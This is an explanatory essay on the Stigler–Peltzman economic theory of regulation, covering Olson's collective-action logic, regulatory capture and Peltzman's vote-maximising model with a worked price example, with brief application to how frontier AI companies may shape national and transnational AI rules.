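# The Stigler–Peltzman economic theory of regulation and the making of AI rules among states

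## Background: who regulation serves, and who writes AI rules across borders

The economic theory of regulation holds that politicians supply rules for business in return for support, such as votes or campaign money, and that the benefits go to the groups able to offer the most. The economist George Stigler set it out in 1971, and Sam Peltzman generalised it in 1976. Scholars first applied it to American industries such as trucking, railways and airlines. It now comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence, because a few very large companies could gain or lose a great deal from rules that many governments are writing at once.

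Stigler began *The Theory of Economic Regulation* by asking why an elected government would adopt a policy that he thought voters would reject in a direct and informed vote. His example was the quotas that the United States then placed on petroleum imports. By his figures, the quotas cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as well.

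The official reason for the oil import quotas was national defence, since a country at war needs its own oil. Stigler found this laughable. A tariff would also have protected domestic producers, and the Treasury would have received the money that went to refiners under the quotas. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and benefit from it.

### Two views of what regulation is for

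Most economists of the period would instead have started from the public-interest view of regulation, which Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues trace to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 collection of essays. In this view, government is a benevolent planner that regulates to correct market failures. For example, a factory's smoke may harm neighbours who have no say in what the factory sells (an externality), a monopolist may overcharge, or the seller of a medicine may know what is in it when the buyer does not. When regulation costs the public money, it does so to achieve some social goal.

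In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) argued that this view assumes that markets left alone are fragile and that regulation costs almost nothing. Anyone who accepts both assumptions will see a market failure behind nearly every law. If the view were right, regulation would be concentrated in industries with monopolies or large externalities, but Posner reported that about fifteen years of research had not found this pattern. Governments controlled prices or entry in trucking, taxis, stockbroking and air travel, where economists saw little need for it.

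Posner argued that influential groups had often wanted the regulatory results that looked like failures. He was replying to defenders of the public-interest view, who had fallen back on the claim that regulation's aims were sound but agencies carried them out badly. Railroads backed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which restricted their freedom to charge different customers different prices, because such pricing was undermining their cartels. The telephone company AT&T pressed for state regulation to end competition. Posner conceded that such cases do not settle the matter, since other groups supported the same laws.

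His more damaging objection was that the public-interest view lacks a mechanism. Economists can explain how people who trade for their own advantage end up allocating resources well, but nobody had given a comparable explanation of how the public's idea of the common good becomes a statute. A policy that helps 51 per cent of voters a little and greatly harms the other 49 per cent is bad policy, but the public-interest view offers no convincing reason to expect the majority to vote it down.

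The economic view explains how regulation comes about. Government can compel people to pay and obey, and many groups want it to use that power on their behalf. Politicians need support, so they supply regulation to the groups that can offer support in return. A rule can therefore pass even if it costs the public twice what it gives an industry, provided the industry can deliver support and the people who bear the cost do not organise against it.

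Posner preferred this theory to its rivals but thought it so elastic that almost any observation could fit it. He also objected that, pushed to its limit, it left no room for a society that knows about interest groups and builds institutions, such as independent courts, to resist them. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, adds that many rules plainly do good. Neither markets nor courts had reliably delivered clean water and safe food before regulators stepped in. The public-interest view is therefore a fair description of some rules, but a much worse explanation of why governments regulate one industry and leave another alone.

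### Influence, benefit and capture

People often call Stigler's theory "capture theory", but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 article. The economic theory covers any group that can obtain favourable rules, including farmers, trade unions and an industry's own customers. Regulatory capture is a narrower idea, in which a regulated industry steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, who also require that the steering be consistent or repeated.

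Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), count industry influence as capture only when it succeeds and the public is worse served as a result. They regard some influence, such as lobbying, testifying and explaining products to officials, as both unavoidable and desirable, particularly in AI, where regulators need technical knowledge that the companies have.

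A rule can also benefit an industry that never asked for it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the example of the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, which raised the cost of entering the business. Established manufacturers stood to gain from both laws, but they fought them hard. Carpenter has also shown mathematically that an unbiased regulator may go easier on older firms because it has more data on them and therefore less doubt about their products. Someone who looked only at which firms benefited would wrongly conclude that these were cases of capture.

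Stigler recommended something close to that inference when he wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll saw the danger in this, because every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will always find some.

A bad rule doesn't prove that an industry was behind it, either. Shleifer's example is the European Union's purchase of Covid vaccines. He suggests that the officials in charge saw their task as getting a low price. They got one, but their contracts left Europe short of doses when other buyers bid more. He attributes this to the narrow incentives of a bureaucracy.

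To separate capture from its lookalikes, Carpenter and Moss propose a standard of proof with three parts:

1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, definitely enough that argument or evidence could refute it.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to account plausibly for an appreciable part of it.

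The third part of the test rules out much of what is offered as evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission enforcing the Act would come to share the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that the letter is evidence of what one interested man expected, not of what the commission then did. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest to meeting all three parts, but they consider the proof of the industry's role incomplete. They accept that so strict a test will miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are currently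 the more common error.

The first part may be the hardest to meet. In an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Carpenter suggests using statutes as the benchmark. If a legislature has passed a law and the courts have upheld it, an agency's departures from that law can count as departures from the public interest. This works fairly well within one country, but states that negotiate a rule among themselves have no common legislature whose intentions could serve as the benchmark.

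There is also little agreement on what AI rules should achieve. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts about this in 17 interviews in early 2024 and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

### Capture that weakens rules

Stigler had in mind rules that protect established firms from newcomers. Industries can also use their influence to remove rules or weaken their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. To illustrate how it might work, they cite rulings by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions the agencies supervised. Banks could also arrange their business to fall under the least demanding regulator.

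Carpenter and Moss suspect that, at least in health, safety and environmental regulation, firms now try to weaken rules more often than they try to obtain rules that protect them from competition. They reason that an industry can unite behind weaker rules because lower compliance costs help nearly every firm, but that it disagrees over barriers to entry because these help some firms and hurt others.

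Capture also comes in degrees. When it is weak, the public is still better off with the rule than without it, but when it is strong, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or started again. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because followers of Stigler have tended to recommend deregulation. That may be sensible when an industry has used a licensing scheme to keep out competitors, but if the industry wanted to get rid of the rule, deregulation gives it the rest of what it wanted.

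According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), technology firms that call promptly for regulation often help to shape it, and so obtain laws that entrench incumbents and suppress competition. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried that industry influence would instead produce weak rules or none. Most of them did not think companies had yet captured American AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the European Union formally adopted its AI Act, so they are better evidence of what people feared than of what has happened since.

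### The companies and the rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of work. In late 2026 the leading ones are all American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes the Gemini models. The definition sets no threshold for how close to the best a company's models must come, so whether it includes Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is a matter of judgement.

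Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the computing power, cloud services and model development on which frontier AI depends. Those firms largely decide what to build and when to release it. States keep the power to regulate them and have begun to use it across borders as well as at home.

A transnational rule is one that shapes conduct in more than one state. It can take several forms:

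- Treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature at Vilnius in September 2024.
- Joint declarations, in which governments state shared intentions without creating legal duties. United Nations members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and a scientific panel on AI that grew out of it met for the first time in July 2026.
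- Technical standards, which specify how to do a job and which firms usually adopt by choice. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, covers the way an organisation manages its AI systems.
- Laws with effect abroad. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies based elsewhere if they put AI systems on the European market.

Many other AI rules apply, or are meant to apply, only within one country. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists Chinese rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content. Most international agreements on AI are non-binding, as Chesterman notes, and few governments took part in making them. In 2024, the United Nations examined the seven most important international AI initiatives and found that only the members of the G7, a group of wealthy industrial democracies, had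 joined them all. At least a hundred states had joined none.

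## Why small groups organise, and what industries ask of the state

The economic theory of regulation has to explain why the few who gain from a rule organise more often than the many who lose from it. Stigler drew on an answer that the economist Mancur Olson had published six years earlier in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson (1965) argued, against the common assumption, that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it, even when they are all rational, stand to gain and agree on what to do.

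The difficulty is that such groups want collective goods. A tariff or tax cut for an industry is a collective good because every firm in the industry benefits from it, whether or not the firm helped pay for the campaign that won it. A firm that benefits without paying is a free rider. Each firm would rather the others paid, but if every firm leaves it to the others, there is no campaign.

### When one member will pay for everyone

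Olson asked when a single member of a group would find it worthwhile to bear the whole cost. Let V be the gain to the group, F the fraction of that gain that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining it. The member receives F × V, so paying alone makes sense only if

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C / V.

Suppose a proposed rule would raise the price of a product and so move $1 billion from consumers to the firms that make it. Either side could get its way with a $10 million campaign if the other side did nothing. The ratio of the campaign's cost to the amount at stake, C / V, is then 1 per cent.

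Five equal firms make the product. Each would receive 20 per cent of the gain, or $200 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole $10 million campaign and still come out $190 million ahead. The product's 100 million consumers would each save $10 if the rule failed. A consumer who paid for the opposing campaign alone would spend $10 million to save $10. Split equally, the campaign would cost each consumer only ten cents, but no single contribution would change the result, and a consumer who paid nothing would still save the $10 if the others paid.

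If all members are equal, F is one divided by their number, so in this example any industry with fewer than 100 firms meets the condition. An industry of a thousand firms could also meet it if one firm were large enough to receive 2 per cent of the gain. The condition depends on the share of the most interested member, and group size matters mainly because that share tends to be smaller in larger groups.

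Meeting the condition does not mean that the group gets as much as it would like. Let T be the amount of the collective good, such as the height of a tariff. A member acting alone chooses the T at which

F × dV/dT = dC/dT,

while the group as a whole would do best where dV/dT = dC/dT. In the five-firm industry, a firm keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar that its campaign brings in. It therefore stops spending once another dollar on the campaign would bring the industry less than $5. The five firms together would profit from going on until another dollar brought in only $1.

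When firms differ in size, the largest tends to pay more than its share of the cost. Suppose one firm has half the industry and five others have a tenth each. The large firm keeps spending until another dollar would bring the industry less than $2. A small firm would spend only where a dollar brought the industry more than $10, and by then the large firm has used up those opportunities. The small firms pay nothing and collect half the gain. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement. The large firm can threaten to spend less, but the threat is weak because spending less would hurt it more than any other firm. Olson thought the same logic might explain why large countries pay more than their share of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

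Stigler later argued in *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974) that free riding among firms is less of a problem than this suggests. He renamed it the "cheap rider" problem and pointed out that firms in the same industry often have different interests. A firm that stays out of a joint campaign may find that the others have asked for something that does not suit it, so many firms have substantial reasons to join.

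### Privileged and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by how much difference one member can make:

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost. The group will probably get what it wants, and may not even need an organisation.
- In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the others notice if one stops contributing and may stop too. Olson thought that such a group could succeed or fail.
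- In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so no member has a reason to, however valuable the collective good would be.

The five firms in the example are a privileged group and the consumers are a latent one. Even a privileged group can fail if each member waits for another to pay, although Olson doubted that firms would keep making that mistake for long. Large groups have the further handicap of having to find their members, reach an agreement and run an office before they obtain anything, and these costs rise with the number of members.

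A latent group can still organise if someone offers a selective incentive, meaning a reward only for contributors or a penalty only for non-contributors. Trade unions have often relied on compulsory membership. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals, educational conventions and help with malpractice suits. In Olson's account, the association's political power was a by-product of these services.

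The history of the American Farm Bureau Federation comes close to a test of this idea. Local farm bureaus had grown up around county agents, who were government-paid farming advisers, and members had priority in getting an agent's help. The federation had 466,000 members in 1921. An agreement then limited the work that agents could do for it, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the federation was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Membership partly recovered after 1933, when the agents began to administer the government's new farm subsidies. Olson concluded that farmers had joined for the agents' help, not for the lobbying. However, farm incomes also fell badly while membership was declining, which may explain some of the loss.

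Most industries have few enough firms to organise without such devices. Of the 1,247 organisations that Olson counted in a congressional index of lobbies for 1946 to 1949, 825 represented business. Many of the associations behind such lobbying were small. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

Business as a whole is less powerful than particular industries. All the firms in a country make up a latent group, and they organise about as badly as other latent groups do. At the National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for American industry in general, about 5 per cent of the members supplied about half the money. An industry does best on questions that few others follow. Olson observed that particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws.

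At the other extreme, some groups have no lobby at all. Olson's examples include consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers. In an appendix added in 1971, he accepted the economist Richard Wagner's criticism that unorganised people still have votes, and that a politician who wants those votes may take up their cause without being lobbied.

### What industries ask for

Olson explained which groups can act. In his 1971 article, Stigler added an account of what an industry would want from the state if it could act, and listed four ways it might use the state's power to compel.

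The most obvious thing an industry can ask of the state is a subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies up to 1968, whether or not they carried any mail, and merchant shipping received almost $3 billion after the Second World War. But Stigler noticed that industries powerful enough to get money usually ask for something else, because a subsidy open to every firm attracts new firms, which share the money until each firm gets little.

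Stigler argued that the American oil industry preferred import quotas to cash because existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. In his view, an industry prefers cash only when higher returns bring in little new supply. Domestic oil producers were in that position because the amount of oil-bearing land is fixed, and he thought cash or a tariff would have suited them just as well as quotas. If the government had considered only the producers' interests, it would have auctioned the quotas instead of giving them away.

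The second benefit is control over entry, through rules that make it harder for new firms to compete with incumbents. Stigler hypothesised that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek such control. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new airline on the main American routes since Congress created the board in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they carried grew enormously. By the late 1960s the authorities were receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences. Stigler could find no respectable economic case for the limits, because a small trucking firm can operate about as cheaply as a large one.

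A tariff keeps out foreign competitors, but, like a subsidy, it does not stop new domestic firms from entering the industry. It gives incumbents a lasting benefit only if the industry depends on a scarce resource, such as oil land, or is already shrinking and the tariff slows its decline.

Thirdly, an industry may want the state to suppress products that compete with its own and encourage products that are used with them. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Airlines supported federal subsidies for airports, and building unions used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

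The last benefit is price-fixing. Olson showed why firms find it hard to fix prices by themselves. A firm outside a cartel can sell more at the cartel's high price and keep the gain, so a cartel usually needs every firm to join. A lobby can work without every firm, because a firm that refuses to contribute takes nothing from those that do. Firms that could never hold a cartel together may therefore manage to campaign for a law that fixes the price for them. Stigler's example was the rule that then forbade American banks to pay interest on current accounts, which spared them from competing for most of their depositors.

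### Costs that keep rivals out

A rule can restrict entry without mentioning it. Suppose a rule costs every firm $10 million a year, whatever its size, because each has to hire outside auditors and run a compliance department. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for an incumbent with $50 billion in revenue, but 10 per cent for a newcomer with $100 million, which may be more than the newcomer's whole profit.

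The incumbent can come out ahead even though it also pays. If the newcomer gives up and the incumbent's profit rises by only 0.1 per cent of its revenue, the incumbent gains $50 million from a rule that costs it $10 million. Stigler made a similar point when he wrote that regulators often slow the growth of new firms. For example, a new savings and loan association, a kind of local mortgage bank, could not pay more than the going rate to attract deposits. Carrigan and Coglianese point to a more open form of the same advantage, the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement so only newcomers have to meet it.

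The newcomer in this example is at a disadvantage only because the cost is fixed. If the rule cost every firm 1 per cent of its revenue, the disadvantage would disappear. A legislature can also exempt firms below a certain size, which gives smaller firms the advantage instead.

Incumbents do not necessarily want such a rule. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket (2021), notes that large firms spent heavily to oppose environmental laws that they could bear more easily than small firms could, as established drug makers had fought the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. One reason may be that an incumbent knows it will pay to comply with a rule but can only guess how many rivals the rule will drive out.

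### What politicians need in return

Stigler's account of the supply side starts from a difference between markets and elections. In a market, people who never travel have no say in the choice between trains and planes, while a company that ships goods every day influences that choice each time it buys transport. In politics, everyone decides at once, on every subject, through representatives who have wide discretion. A voter who would lose a few dollars from a policy has no good reason to spend an evening studying it. In an essay for ProMarket, Sam Peltzman calls these voters "rationally ignorant", a phrase from the political economist Anthony Downs. Producers have much more at stake, so they have good reason to be well informed.

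Stigler wrote that representatives would certainly vote against harmful policies if they could count on being re-elected afterwards. But if a representative refuses ten large industries what they want, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging. The voters who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards do not form a coalition that can save the representative's seat.

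An industry that seeks regulation has to supply the two things a party needs, votes and resources. To win votes, it pays for campaigns to persuade its own members and other industries the measure would affect. The resources may be campaign contributions, help with fund-raising or jobs for party workers. Stigler also guessed, without testing it, that legislators take much of their reward outside politics, and that this is why so many of them are lawyers. He reasoned that a company can reward a legislator who is a lawyer by hiring his law firm, but would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

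The amount an industry must spend to get legislation depends on its size and on competition between political parties. A large industry asks for more and provokes more opposition, so it has to spend more, but Stigler thought that the cost rises more slowly than the size of the industry. Very small industries are therefore shut out unless they have some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district where they have more influence. Competition between parties keeps the cost down because an industry can turn to the opposition if the governing party demands too much. Stigler expected a dominant party to charge more.

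### What industries do not get

Even a successful industry does not obtain the rules that would maximise its profits. Stigler gave three reasons.

One is that politics changes the balance of power inside the industry. In a market, a firm's influence on price is in proportion to its output. In politics, small firms count for more than their output would suggest, and they use this to get a larger share. The first quotas under the oil import programme, for the second half of 1959, show the pattern:

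| Oil the refinery used per day (thousand barrels) | Import quota as a share of that oil |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 11.4% |
| 10–20 | 10.4% |
| 20–30 | 9.5% |
| 30–60 | 8.5% |
| 60–100 | 7.6% |
| 100–150 | 6.6% |
| 150–200 | 5.7% |
| 200–300 | 4.7% |
| 300 and above | 3.8% |

A purely profit-seeking cartel would have had no reason to favour its smallest members in this way. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. Small firms can often leave large firms to pay for the campaign, and can then claim a more than proportionate share of the benefits.

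Procedure is a second limit, because public bodies have to hold hearings and follow rules, and the delay costs money. Stigler cited research by Robert Gerwig, which found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review.

Finally, an industry that asks the government to regulate it cannot stop other groups from influencing the rules. Television companies would have earned more if the government had put more channels in the big cities, but smaller communities pressed for stations of their own. Railways could not simply close a line that lost money, because the towns along it objected.

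### Stigler's two tests

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of American state law, and the better-known test concerns limits on the weight of trucks. Before 1925 trucks worked almost entirely within cities. By 1930 they carried about 4 per cent of freight between cities, and the railways were trying to hold them back through state regulation. The railways were almost certainly behind some of the laws. Texas and Louisiana, for example, limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

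To look for the same influence across the country, Stigler took each state's weight limit in 1932–33 and related it to three things:

weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (good roads)

The "farm trucks" variable is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers. Stigler expected farmers to insist on generous weight limits where this number was high. "Length of rail haul" is the average distance that railways carried freight. He expected railways with long hauls to object less, because trucks competed best over short distances. "Good roads" is the percentage of a state's highways with a high-quality surface, which heavy trucks would damage less.

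All three estimates pointed in the direction Stigler expected. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and about 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. Together, the three factors accounted for half of the variation among states in the four-wheel limits (R² = 0.502) and a quarter in the six-wheel limits (R² = 0.243). He wrote that all three were statistically significant, but the t-statistic for roads in the six-wheel equation (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 1.15, below the usual standard of about 2.

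Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter, note that population density could also produce this kind of correlation. In a thinly populated state, railways have to carry goods further to reach people, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people on the road. Such a state could have long rail hauls and high weight limits without any lobbying by railways. Stigler's equations include no measure of population density, so they cannot separate the two explanations. The Texas and Louisiana laws are harder to explain without lobbying, but they are evidence from only two states.

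The second test concerned occupational licences, which keep out competitors because practising without one is a crime. Stigler looked at when each state first licensed 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it made up a larger share of the workforce, and so had more votes, and if more of its members lived in large cities, where they could organise easily.

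The results were weak. Of the 22 estimates, two for each occupation, Stigler counted nine as significant, all in the expected direction. The two factors explained a third of the variation among states for veterinarians, and less than 1 per cent for embalmers. He conceded that the results were "not robust" and partly blamed his data. For example, he used 1930 data for barbers, although 14 states had begun licensing them by 1910.

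When Stigler pooled the occupations, living in large cities had a clear effect (a t-statistic of 4.00), but the size of the occupation had no detectable effect (0.59). Ease of organising seems to have mattered, but having more votes did not visibly help, which fits Olson's part of the argument better than Stigler's addition to it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out, however, that a public-interest account predicts much the same pattern. If licences protect customers who cannot judge a dentist's skill, they do most good where there are many dentists and many patients.

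Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. The licensed ones had higher average incomes, $8,741 against $5,768. Their members also worked less often for businesses, which would have had a reason and the means to oppose a licence. Professions that recruited nationally, such as engineers, had no licence or only a partial one, which he attributed to the difficulty of regulating one part of a market. The income gap proves little, because a licence that limits competition should itself raise incomes. Stigler assumed that the gap had existed before licensing, but he did not show it. He claimed only "a modicum" of support from the comparison.

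### What the critics leave standing

The thin evidence is one of four weaknesses that Carrigan and Coglianese find in the article, and overstatement is another. Stigler wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", but within about ten years the United States had abolished much of the regulation he had in mind, including controls that protected incumbents in airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas. Congress had also passed consumer and environmental laws that industry opposed. In Stigler's defence, Carrigan and Coglianese add that the same article says not every large industry can get what it wants.

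They also object that Stigler treated legislators and officials as one group. A legislator needs votes and campaign money, but the official who applies the law does not run for office, so an industry has to influence the two in different ways. Later economists have studied this distinction at length. The remaining weakness is the theory's narrow view of motives. Some people join an agency because they believe in its purpose, and anyone who assumes they act only out of self-interest will misread what they do.

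Cary Coglianese, in a separate essay for ProMarket, questions how new the argument was. Several historians and political scientists had already described industries that used regulation for their own benefit, and Olson had worked out most of the logic. Coglianese still thinks the article deserves its reputation because it persuaded scholars to look at rule-makers' incentives instead of assuming, as many had, that a rule exists because the public needs it.

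Stigler's way of measuring influence has also lasted. He tested whether the weight limits that states set for trucks varied with the railways' interests, rather than whether railways controlled a state government. Carrigan and Coglianese recommend the same approach for studying capture, because industry influence is nearly always a matter of degree. They also advise studying separately when a government adopts a rule, what the rule requires and how officials enforce it, since an industry may have more influence over one of these than another.

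Peltzman argues in his ProMarket essay that the theory explains how regulation works once it exists much better than it explains why regulation begins or ends. Industries often fight a new regulator, but once they have one, they learn to deal with it and then resist further change.

He had seen this himself. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that was considering more competition in rail and road freight. Trucking firms and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, lobbied hard to keep the existing rules. The railways and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain from reform but did little to support it. The plan was dropped after the Republican leader in the House of Representatives told the committee that it had to be, because most of the House's 435 members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts.

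That leader was Gerald Ford. As president in 1975, he told the same Council to have a deregulation bill ready within 18 months. Within five years everything on the committee's old list had become law. Peltzman's explanation is that high inflation had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and Congress had tired of paying for the losses of a bankrupt railway it had taken over. The truckers were as well organised in 1975 as in 1971, at least at first, so organisation alone cannot explain why they lost. The cost to everyone else had risen. Peltzman's 1976 model supplied a formal way to weigh that cost against what an industry offers, which Stigler's article lacked.

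## How a politician divides the gains: Peltzman's model

In Stigler's account, interest groups bid for the state's help and one of them wins. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman compared this to an auction for the right to tax everyone else. He accepted that the winner would usually be a small group but doubted that it would take everything.

Too many regulated industries had to share their gains for regulation to serve the industry alone. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily 1989) recounts Posner's example of the passenger trains that American railways had to keep running after they wanted to drop them. In a later survey, *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, Peltzman (1981) added that the Interstate Commerce Commission made railways keep far more capacity than they needed, which he called a huge tax on railway owners for the benefit of a few shippers.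 A commission that only ran a cartel for the railways would be unlikely to have imposed it.

Stigler noticed that industries do not get everything they want, but treated this as a detail. Peltzman set out to derive it from the politician's interests.

### The size of the winning group

He began by putting Stigler's argument into a formula. A politician chooses which group to benefit at everyone else's expense, and wants the largest possible majority, M:

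M = n·f − (N − n)·h

- N is the number of potential voters.
- n is the number of people in the group that benefits.
- f is the net probability that a member of that group supports the politician.
- h is the net probability that someone outside the group, who bears the cost, opposes the politician.

A voter who knows nothing about the policy adds nothing to either side, whether that voter stays at home or votes at random. The probability f depends on g, the net gain to each member of the group:

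g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

T is the total amount the politician transfers to the group, K is what the group spends on campaigns and lobbying to soften opposition, and C(n) is the cost of organising n people. The probability h rises with the rate at which the politician taxes outsiders and falls with the campaign money spent on each outsider.

Suppose there are a million voters and $10 million to transfer, and ignore K and C(n). If one person gets all the money, the politician gains at most one vote. If 10,000 people get $1,000 each and half of them vote for the politician in return, the politician gains 5,000 votes. The other 990,000 people lose about $10 each, and if one in 500 of them cares enough to vote against the politician, the politician loses 1,980 votes, for a net gain of 3,020. If instead half the electorate gets $20 each, the other half pays for it, and one voter in 200 on each side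 responds, the votes cancel out and the politician gains nothing.

Peltzman showed that poor information keeps the winning group small in two ways. If people seldom notice a gain, the politician has to make each person's gain large and so can favour only a few. The politician can also safely spread a loss over many people if they seldom notice it.

Peltzman was less sure about the cost of organising, which Stigler had also thought would keep the group small. Higher organising costs leave less for each member, which is a reason to have fewer members. But they also leave less money for winning over opponents, which is a reason to have more members, since a larger group leaves fewer opponents to win over. Stigler's conclusion holds only if the first effect is stronger, which the model doesn't guarantee.

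### Why the winners get less than they could

Let B be the taxable wealth of each person outside the group and t the tax rate, and let a subscript stand for a rate of change, so that f_g is the extra support from another dollar of gain. The politician does best where

f_g·(B + t·B_t) = h_t.

The left side is the extra support, per taxpayer, from raising the tax slightly, and the right side is the extra opposition. The term B + t·B_t is the extra revenue. It falls as the tax rises, because heavier taxes shrink taxable wealth, and it reaches zero at the rate that raises the most money.

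The winning group wants the politician to choose the rate that gains it the most. But close to that rate, a further increase brings the group almost nothing and still angers the people who pay, so the politician sets a lower one. A government-run cartel therefore earns its members less than the same firms could earn if they managed to hold a private cartel together. This would be true even if organising and campaigning cost nothing.

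The politician can also treat members of the same group differently, so the winning coalition can include both consumers and producers. Some consumers may respond strongly to a low price while others hardly notice a high one. The politician may then gain by subsidising the first kind and charging the second kind more. By the same reasoning, some producers may pay for a policy that benefits most of their industry.

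### Choosing a price

For industries in which the government controls prices and entry, Peltzman replaced the count of voters with a more general majority function:

M = M(p, π)

Here p is the price and π is the producers' profit. The politician's support rises with profit and falls as the price goes up. Profit itself depends on the price and on production costs, c:

π = f(p, c)

Peltzman reused the letter f, which now stands for the profit at a given price and cost, not for a probability. To find the price that gives the most support, he wrote the problem as a Lagrangian, a standard way to maximise one quantity when another limits it:

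L = M(p, π) + λ(π − f(p, c))

At the maximum, M_p = λ·f_p and M_π = −λ. Eliminating λ gives

M_π·f_p = −M_p.

A slightly higher price brings producers extra profit (f_p), and each extra dollar of profit brings the politician extra support (M_π). The higher price also reduces consumers' support (−M_p). The politician raises the price until a further small increase would gain as much support from producers as it would lose from consumers.

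At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak and a small change in price hardly affects it, so f_p is zero. As long as consumers react at all, the right-hand side of the equation is above zero, so f_p must also be above zero at the price the politician chooses. Profit is still rising with the price at that point, so the chosen price is below the monopoly price. At the competitive price, the politician gains support by raising the price if a dollar of profit wins more support than a dollar taken from consumers loses, which is usually the case when producers are organised.

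### A worked example

Suppose that customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and that each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. Let the politician's support be

2 × profit + 1 × consumer surplus.

A dollar of profit then counts twice as much as a dollar of consumer surplus. These fixed weights are a simplification, because Peltzman assumed that each further dollar to either side would bring less support than the one before.

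Support is greatest where 2(120 − 2p) = 100 − p, which gives p = 46.67.

| | Competition | Regulation | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 46.67 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 53.33 | 40 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,422 | 1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 1,422 | 800 |
| Politician's support | 3,200 | 4,267 | 4,000 |

A politician who started at the monopoly price could please consumers with little loss to producers. Cutting the price from 60 to 59 lowers the producers' profit by only 1 and gives consumers 40.5. Each further cut lowers profit by more than the last, and once the price reaches 46.67, cutting it further is no longer worthwhile for the politician.

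The price the politician chooses depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, it would be 20, the competitive price. If a dollar of profit counted three times as much as a dollar of consumer surplus, the price would be 52, and if it counted ten times as much, 57.89. The calculation also assumes that every customer's support matters to the politician, but a politician would have little reason to care about customers in another country.

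Peltzman took the weights as given. He compared them to a shopper's tastes, which economists usually leave unexplained when they study the effects of changes in prices or incomes. His model therefore leaves out much of what Stigler and Olson wanted to know, since the weights describe who has power. And because the weights are unexplained, some set of them would fit any regulated price between the competitive and monopoly levels, so such a price is weak evidence for the model. The model's predictions about change are easier to test.

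### Which industries attract regulation

A politician has most to gain from regulating an industry whose price is far from the one that wins the most support. In the example, regulating a competitive industry raises support by 1,067 and regulating a monopoly raises it by 267. An oligopoly, in which a few firms partly compete, might already charge 50, so regulating it would add only 17.

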